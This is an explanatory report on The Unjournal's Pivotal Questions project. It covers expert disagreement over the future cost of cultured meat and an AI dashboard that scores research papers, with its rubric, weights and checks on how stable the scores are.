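The two questions from Founders Pledge are closely tied to how donors choose between charities. Donors who compare a therapy charity with one that hands out malaria nets have to put happiness and survival on one scale, and the conversion rate can change which charity comes out ahead. The Unjournal held a workshop on both questions on 16 March 2026 and continued the discussion online. Progress had been slow. According to the log, The Unjournal had trouble finding researchers who would commit, and one PhD student had to cut back to prepare for the job market.

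### The cost of cultured meat

The project's most detailed public record concerns its question about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks. The Unjournal had no partner organization for this question, so it worked out for itself which decisions an answer might inform. The main one was how much animal-welfare funders should invest in the technology.

Such a funder ultimately wants to know how much animal suffering a donation would prevent. That depends on how research spending affects production cost, and how cost then affects prices, what people eat and how many animals farmers raise. The team chose to focus on production cost because researchers had studied it in detail and disagreed about it. It preferred cost to price because price also depends on competition. A company with no rivals can charge far more than its meat costs to make. In a competitive market, the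 lowest price that can last is about the average cost at an efficient plant. The final question was what the average cost of producing a kilogram of cultured chicken would be, across all large plants, in 2031, 2036 and 2051.

Existing models produced very different cost estimates for cultured meat. David Humbird's model, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned, estimated about $37 to $51 per kilogram, while a 2024 model linked to the company Believer Meats estimated about $14. Rethink Priorities had relied heavily on Humbird's model for *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, in which six people, one of them a specialist, forecast production. The panel gave a 54% chance that annual output would stay below 100,000 tonnes through 2051 and only a 9% chance that it would pass 50 million. World meat production, excluding seafood, was 346 million tonnes in 2018.

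The Unjournal published two evaluations of this forecast in September 2025. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found it well designed but misleading. The 9% average hid that two of the six forecasters had given chances above 40%, and the forecasters had no chance to discuss their differences. Reference material for the panel had also overstated the cost of one ingredient a thousandfold. One of the report's authors replied that this looked like a typo and might have had a small influence. Manheim objected more fundamentally that the report presented cost models too much like predictions, when they describe what would happen under stated conditions. Manheim acknowledged that this criticism partly reflected views formed before the report existed.

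The second evaluator, cell biologist Estere Seinkmane, argued that the forecast was out of date. Companies were claiming costs below $20 per kilogram, and regulators had approved about eight products. The Unjournal's *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* lists overall ratings of 85 from Manheim and 70 from Seinkmane.

Later events raised doubts about both the high and the low cost estimates. In December 2025 the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, found that Humbird might have overestimated the cost of amino acids by a factor of two to ten. Believer Meats, whose low cost estimate Seinkmane had cited, closed the same month. The Unjournal cautioned that a company can fail for reasons unrelated to its production costs.

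On 8 May 2026 The Unjournal held an online workshop with 24 participants. They disagreed about whether gene-edited cells could do without expensive growth factors, whether cheap plant extracts could replace purified amino acids, how companies would pay for large plants, and whether even the pessimistic models were too optimistic. The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026) includes eight estimates of the cost in 2036. Some respondents also gave the chance that funding cultured meat would help animals more than the alternatives would:

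| Respondent | Cost in 2036, $/kg | 80% interval | Chance that funding it beats the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FN" | 1 | none given | 30% |
| Andrew Stout, Tufts University | 8 | 4–12 | none given |
| Matt McNulty, Tufts University | 10 | 2–100 | 85% |
| "PersonABC", industry | 20 | 15–30 | 15% |
| Elliot Swartz, Good Food Institute | 25 | 18–40 | none given |
| Zhuoran Du, University of New South Wales | 50 | 30–80 | 40% |
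| Claire Bomkamp, Good Food Institute | 60 | 30–90 | none given |
| Stefano Lattanzi, Bruno Cell | 100 | 80–200 | 92% |

The experts' cost estimates differ by a factor of 100, and some of the intervals don't overlap. A bigger problem for the project is that, as the last column shows, the experts who expected cultured meat to be cheap weren't keener on funding it, as they should have been if cost settled the question. Lattanzi, who runs a cultured-meat company, expected the highest cost and was the most confident that funding was worthwhile. "FN" expected the lowest cost and thought funding would probably do less good than the alternatives. "PersonABC" doubted that $100,000, the sum in the question, would make any difference to the industry. Five answers, at least two of them from people in the industry, are weak evidence. Still, they suggest that the team may have picked the part of the chain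 that researchers could study best, even though funders' decisions depend more on timing and on what an extra donation achieves.

A funder as partner might have noticed this sooner. The published list of participants names nobody from Coefficient Giving or Animal Charity Evaluators.

The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026), drafted with AI assistance and last updated on 11 May, says the combined estimate was not ready because participants were still revising their answers. The Unjournal was also arranging evaluations of the main cost models and planned a synthesis. No synthesis on any of the four questions seems to have appeared since. The Unjournal also dropped a forecasting tournament with prizes in August 2025 for lack of money, and Metaculus' *Predict the median of experts' beliefs over "the average production cost"* (2025), a question that closes on 31 December 2026, had no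 forecasts when the site listed it.

### A paper from every EA-funded organization

The Unjournal plans to evaluate work from each research organization with substantial EA funding, using existing grants as its starting point. Under this plan, it asks the organizations to propose work for evaluation, whereas in Pivotal Questions it asks the users of research what they need to know. The Unjournal first asked forum readers whether it should do this with or without the organizations' permission, then settled on its usual permission rules.

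A large organization might nominate one piece of research per division. If an organization nominates nothing, The Unjournal will choose whatever seems most influential or most heavily promoted. It may make exceptions, for example when publicity could spread dangerous information. Its list still included Faunalytics, which studies attitudes to animals, and AI Impacts. The list was rough, and a commenter pointed out that it showed only half of what one funder had donated to ALLFED.

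Reinstein argues that anyone who takes money to do useful research should have some of it publicly evaluated. Donors could reasonably require this, and it would cover organizations whose papers might never be chosen by vote. The team also hopes to learn how far people should trust EA-funded research in general. Choosing papers at random from each organization would test that better than letting the organizations choose.

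### Dependence on funders, and proof of influence

Starting from funders' questions could make The Unjournal neglect everyone else. Half of the pilot questions came from a single organization, and none came from a government or from a funder outside effective altruism, although The Unjournal said in its 2024 announcement that it hoped to include organizations with weaker ties to the movement. EA Funds, another funder in the movement, gave a grant that supported the work from November 2024 to August 2025. Under the plan, questions should also matter "over the next few years", which disadvantages research whose benefits arrive slowly or through other research.

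In reply, The Unjournal can point out that it still chooses most papers in the ordinary way, and that people other than funders can use the answers. A health ministry choosing between treating depression and vaccinating children, for example, also has to compare happiness with survival. The cultured-meat question concerns 2051, even though the grants it might inform are closer. These replies work as long as the project only adds to the existing approach. But in the announcement, The Unjournal also raised the possibility of replacing that approach if the pilot succeeded. A study of how courts affect economic growth might then go unevaluated because no funder had asked about it.

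The second worry is that The Unjournal's influence on funders is poorly documented. It told potential donors that its work had "shaped animal welfare funding priorities", but it named no grant that changed. The harm it hoped to correct is just as poorly documented. The Unjournal had the impression that the Rethink Priorities forecast had reduced support for cultured meat, and Manheim stated this as fact, citing only "discussions since 2022". The account of GiveWell's reaction to the water evaluation also comes from private conversations. Such reports may well be accurate, since grantmakers often speak more freely in private, but outsiders can't check them, and The Unjournal has an interest in remembering the encouraging ones.

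Pivotal Questions could produce better evidence, because participants write down their beliefs before they see the evaluations. If Founders Pledge published its conversion rate beforehand and a different one afterwards, outsiders could see the change, though they would still have to rule out other causes. For example, an expert who became more pessimistic about cultured meat during 2026 might have been reacting to the closure of Believer Meats. The strongest evidence would be a funder's public explanation of what it would have done without the evaluation. GiveWell already publishes its reasoning on water, so it could add a few sentences about the evaluation with little effort.

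## AI models score the candidates, 2026

Whether The Unjournal starts from a paper or a funder's question, someone has to know of a paper before proposing it. Field specialists can read only a small part of what social scientists post. In 2026 the team began using AI models to search more widely and score the results.

On 15 April, Reinstein (2026) announced a public dashboard in the EA Forum post *Potentially impactful research*. Its software finds recent papers through NBER, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR, a European network of economists), the preprint servers arXiv and SSRN, and the academic search services Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It also collects research from the AI company Anthropic and papers linked in EA Forum posts. Language models, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, then score each paper. According to The Unjournal, by May the search also covered Google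 DeepMind and several AI governance research groups.

Reinstein warned that the scores were not yet well calibrated, that he had spent little on computing, and that many of the suggestions were "mediocre". In a shorter notice, *Unjournal AI-assisted research prioritization dashboard (very early prototype)*, the team said it was sharing the tool for feedback, "not because it's producing great output yet". At that stage the models were given only a paper's abstract and basic details such as its authors. An abstract usually gives the topic and the main result, which is enough for a rough judgment of relevance, but it rarely shows whether a meta-analysis left out eligible studies, as evaluators thought the one on water had. By August the models gave every paper a standard score and analysed the more promising ones in greater depth.

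Mediocre suggestions can be useful if people can discard them quickly. Suppose only one suggestion in twenty deserves a serious look, and a team member needs three minutes to dismiss each of the others. Finding a good paper then takes about an hour, which may be less than a specialist would spend searching by hand. Good papers with low scores are a bigger problem, because nobody is likely to look at them. The Unjournal (2026) said in September that its team makes the final decisions, but the scores affect which papers the team sees.

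### The rubric

The models score each criterion from 0 to 10. The May version of the rubric describes what high and low scores mean:

| Criterion | High score | Low score (1–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision relevance | 9–10: directly informs a current decision by a major funder or policymaker, such as GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates | No clear connection to decisions about global welfare |
| Timing | 9–10: a working paper from the last six months, without peer review, whose authors want feedback | Old published work with established peer review |
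| Influence | 9–10: policy documents, government reports or funders' analyses already cite it | Purely academic, with no clear path to influence |
| Method | 7 or more: prominent, decision-relevant work, with little further checking | A literature review, an opinion piece or purely conceptual work |
| Prominence | 9–10: an NBER paper, a top journal, a Nobel laureate, over 500 citations or major media coverage | An unknown author with no institution behind the work |

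Every NBER paper gets a prominence score of at least 8, and every paper from CEPR, the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund gets at least 7.

The rubric also has rules for particular areas, which The Unjournal had revised by September. In the May version, development economics and health in poorer countries were the strongest areas, and the models were to look for randomized trials or statistical methods that approximate them. The models were to rate evidence on animal-welfare interventions highly and accept surveys of what people would choose or pay as a proper method. Papers on AI governance had to be genuinely quantitative. Surveys, formal models and mixed methods were acceptable, but conceptual essays were not. In general, the models were not to mark down a field for lacking randomized trials if nobody could run them.

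The rule on AI governance is hard to apply to some prominent work. A policy paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others argues that AI could speed up its own development until years of progress take months, and urges governments to prepare. In its notes, The Unjournal called the timing especially good because of media and policy attention, but warned that the paper might be too much of a synthesis to evaluate as quantitative social science. Reinstein said this was a big concern for him too, and asked for evidence of the media attention.

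By September there was a sixth criterion, the value of evaluation, or how much an independent evaluation would add. It is the closest of the six to what The Unjournal wants to know, and it counts as much as decision relevance in the main score. No published description of a high or low score on it has been found, so outsiders can't tell what separates an 8 from a 5.

### How the weights change the ranking

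In May The Unjournal used one set of weights for prominent work and another for less-prominent work. By September it also offered two scores for display. Evaluation priority estimates how useful it would be to commission an evaluation. Research relevance estimates how important, rigorous and useful the research itself might be. The weights, in per cent, are:

| Criterion | Prominent work (May) | Less-prominent work (May) | Evaluation priority (September) | Research relevance (September) |
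|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision relevance | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Value of evaluation | not used | not used | 30 | 0 |
| Timing | 25 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Method | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Influence | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Prominence | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Method counts for more in less-prominent work because, as the team's earlier guidance implied, criticizing a flawed paper that nobody uses achieves little. The May weight on prominence is harder to explain. It was twice as high for less-prominent work as for prominent work, even though less-prominent papers almost by definition score low on prominence. A paper that scored 2 instead of 9 on prominence lost seven points out of 100, after the team had already put it in a separate group for being obscure. By September, prominence was "context only" for less-prominent work, which removed this penalty.

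A hypothetical example shows how far the two September scores can differ. Paper A is new and prominent, but its method is doubtful. Paper B is rigorous, and other experts have already checked it.

| Paper | Decision relevance | Value of evaluation | Timing | Method | Influence | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Paper A's evaluation priority is 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.7, or 77 out of 100. The same formula gives Paper B 52. For research relevance, Paper A gets 0.4 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.15 × 9 = 6.95, or 69.5 out of 100, and Paper B gets 79. The Unjournal should evaluate Paper A first, although a funder looking for research to rely on should read Paper B first.

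B loses 18 points to A on the value of evaluation and 12 on timing, and regains 5 on method. Both losses are largely because experts have already reviewed B. With the May weights for prominent work, which didn't include the value of evaluation, A would still have scored 77 but B would have scored 66. The new criterion therefore more than doubles the gap, and part of the increase may come from counting B's existing reviews twice.

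In May The Unjournal told the models to give prominent papers at least 7 for method if the papers were relevant, and to leave judgments of quality to the evaluators. If the models still followed that rule, A's doubtful method would score 7 instead of 4. Its evaluation priority would rise by only three points, to 80, but its research relevance would rise from 69.5 to 77, almost level with B. The rule makes sense for choosing what to evaluate, but it is a poor basis for telling readers which research is rigorous.

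Setting the weight on prominence to zero doesn't remove the advantage of being well known, because authors with policy connections can still score higher for influence. Readers who disagree with the weights can set their own, but this changes only what they see.

### Combining human and AI ratings

Since August, if people have rated a paper, its default score has combined their ratings with the AI's. People can give a quick vote on a five-step scale from "--" to "++", or fill in a longer form to give a detailed rating. Suppose the AI gives a paper 77, a team member's detailed rating is 50, and a quick vote counts as 70. The AI's score has a weight of 3, the detailed rating 4 and the quick vote 1, so the combined score is (3 × 77 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 70) ÷ 8, or about 63.

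In the May version, a score of 75 or more meant "prioritize now", 50 to 74 meant "monitor", 25 to 49 meant low priority, and anything below 25 was out of scope. One sceptical team member is enough to move the paper from "prioritize now" to "monitor". This seems reasonable if the team member has read the paper and the model has read only the abstract. But a combined score of 63 doesn't show whether everyone gave the paper about 63 or they disagreed sharply, and sharp disagreement is a better reason to discuss it.

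The Unjournal calls the weights "admittedly ad hoc". A standard statistical method would set them from evidence, weighting each rating in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. This gives the most accurate average if the errors are independent. Weights of 3 for the AI, 4 for a careful rater and 1 for a quick vote would then be right if, compared with a careful rater's typical error, the AI's were about 15% larger and a quick vote's were twice as large. Measuring these errors would require a better judgment of each paper's priority to compare the ratings with, such as the average of many careful ratings.

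The errors may not be independent in practice. The Unjournal asks a second rater not to look at the first person's rating, but a team member who finds a paper by sorting the dashboard has probably already seen its AI score. If the AI's 77 raises that person's rating from 50 to 60, the combined score becomes about 68, and the AI has influenced it both directly and through the person's rating.

### Agreement with the team

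The Unjournal calibrated the AI's scores against 353 of its team's prioritization decisions. It compares the scores with people's ratings and applies a correction for each field. For example, if the models scored animal-welfare papers eight points lower than the team did on average, the correction might add eight points to each. This would raise animal-welfare papers relative to those from other fields, but it wouldn't improve the ranking within animal welfare, because every score in that field would rise by the same amount.

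Calibration of this kind also takes the team's past choices as the standard, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any bias toward famous authors. A stronger test would be to score papers before the team considers them and then see which ones it chooses. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, which asks Coefficient Giving to fund research on AI evaluation, includes tests on future decisions. It also proposes checking whether the models' ratings change with the wording of the instructions or with the authors' names and institutions.

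More is known about how AI models rate the quality of research. Klotzbücher and colleagues asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to rate 60 papers using the same guidelines as the human evaluators. The model's ranking by overall quality agreed with the evaluators' rankings at least as well as those rankings agreed with one another. In a pilot with 55 papers, AI and human ratings correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion, according to the grant proposal. The ratings of some papers differed widely. Human experts put a paper on forest regeneration at the 50th percentile, and GPT-5 Pro put it at the 87th.

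These results are encouraging for AI evaluation but are only indirect evidence about the dashboard. Papers A and B show that a good judge of quality could still choose the wrong paper to evaluate. Judging priority also requires information about who might use a paper and what other experts have already said about it, and an abstract contains little of this.

The most useful measure of agreement between a model and the team would focus on the highest-ranked papers. The Unjournal expects to commission evaluations of only a few candidates, so it advises people rating AI papers to focus on distinguishing those around the 80th to 95th percentiles. A model's scores could closely match the team's across hundreds of papers because it gives low scores to the obviously irrelevant ones, without helping to choose among the best twenty.

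In August the team opened a calibration page where anyone can rate real examples and then see the existing score. Visitors can also challenge the lessons the AI has drawn from each example. Reinstein called the page very preliminary and said he needed to look at it more carefully himself.

### Do the scores depend on the prompt?

On 27 August 2026 Bob Kubinec replied to the forum announcement. He thought the dashboard was a good use of language models, and suggested measuring how stable the scores were across different prompts and models. Reinstein agreed four days later that this would be valuable, and said he had mainly thought about whether the AI agreed with people. He expected a more stable setup to be better, since instability probably just adds noise. If the prompt's wording made little difference, he added, the team could stop working on perfecting it.

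Reinstein posted a first stability report on 1 September and asked Kubinec whether it was going in the right direction. The report covers 24 papers and 192 ratings, an average of eight per paper. The Unjournal describes it on the dashboard as an "exploratory diagnostic" and gives no headline result there.

A test on 24 papers could reveal serious instability, but it can't measure stability precisely. If two prompts produced rankings with a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The choice of prompt would hardly matter if the true correlation were 0.9, but it could easily change which papers reached the team if the correlation were 0.6.

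If the scores turn out to vary, the team could average several of them. If eight ratings had independent errors of about eight points each, their average would have an error of just under three points. But averaging can't remove an error that every prompt and model shares. A model that overrates NBER papers by ten points may do so however the team words its instructions, and its scores would still look stable.

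### Wider searches and disputed questions

Automatic searches can miss important research that is scattered across small fields. By August the team had added targeted searches on four subjects: the economics of animal welfare, AI's effects on global health and development, evidence on armed conflict, and large studies of global catastrophic risks. The dashboard labels the papers these searches found, so that readers don't mistake the team's focus on animal welfare for evidence that a fifth of economics is about animals. It also has separate views for conflict research and legal scholarship.

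The team also uses living literature reviews, which experts update as new research appears. Coefficient Giving pays for the ones on the dashboard. A scan of 11 of them found 85 potentially relevant papers. An expert has already judged these papers worth discussing, which a keyword search can't guarantee. However, the choice of reviews depends partly on one funder's interests.

Another addition links papers to questions people disagree about. The Unjournal keeps a hand-picked list of posts from the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, in which writers state an uncertainty that matters to their conclusions or explain what would change their minds. Each entry records the belief and why it matters, and some include a possible Pivotal Question. By August the list had about 286 entries, including The Unjournal's own Pivotal Questions, and the software had matched 363 papers to at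 least one entry, with an explanation for each match.

This could bring the definition of relevance closer to practice, because a paper that might resolve a stated disagreement has a better chance of changing a decision. But a match may show only that the paper and the post share a topic. The software gave an economic model of AI's effects up to 2030 an 82% match with a conference report on AI's economic future. Reinstein objected that the display named the report but not the actual question, which was whether AI's effects would show up by 2030 in figures such as workers' share of income. A model that assumes how fast AI will spread can't settle that. The list also comes almost entirely from two forums with ties to effective altruism, so it has the same tilt as the research agendas the team consults.

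### A simpler decision since October

The Unjournal changed the human side of the process on 1 October 2026. For about the next ten papers, until it has more funding, it will commission an evaluation once two members of its management team strongly approve. Anyone can nominate a paper. The team announces each provisional choice internally, and everyone, including the field specialists, has a week to object. If nobody raises a strong doubt, the evaluation goes ahead.

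The new rule gives the AI score no formal role, and no score on the dashboard is enough to send a paper to evaluators. The rule should also be much faster than collecting two ratings and holding a vote. But it gives managers more power, and a busy specialist who doesn't reply is now counted as consenting. A specialist who would have rated a paper 40 may not feel strongly enough to block it.

The models' scores can still affect the selection because they determine which papers appear near the top of a manager's screen. The team could check how much this matters by having specialists rate a random sample of low-scoring papers without seeing the scores. If the specialists found several that deserved evaluation, the team would know that good candidates were appearing too low on the dashboard, and which kinds of research to search for by hand.
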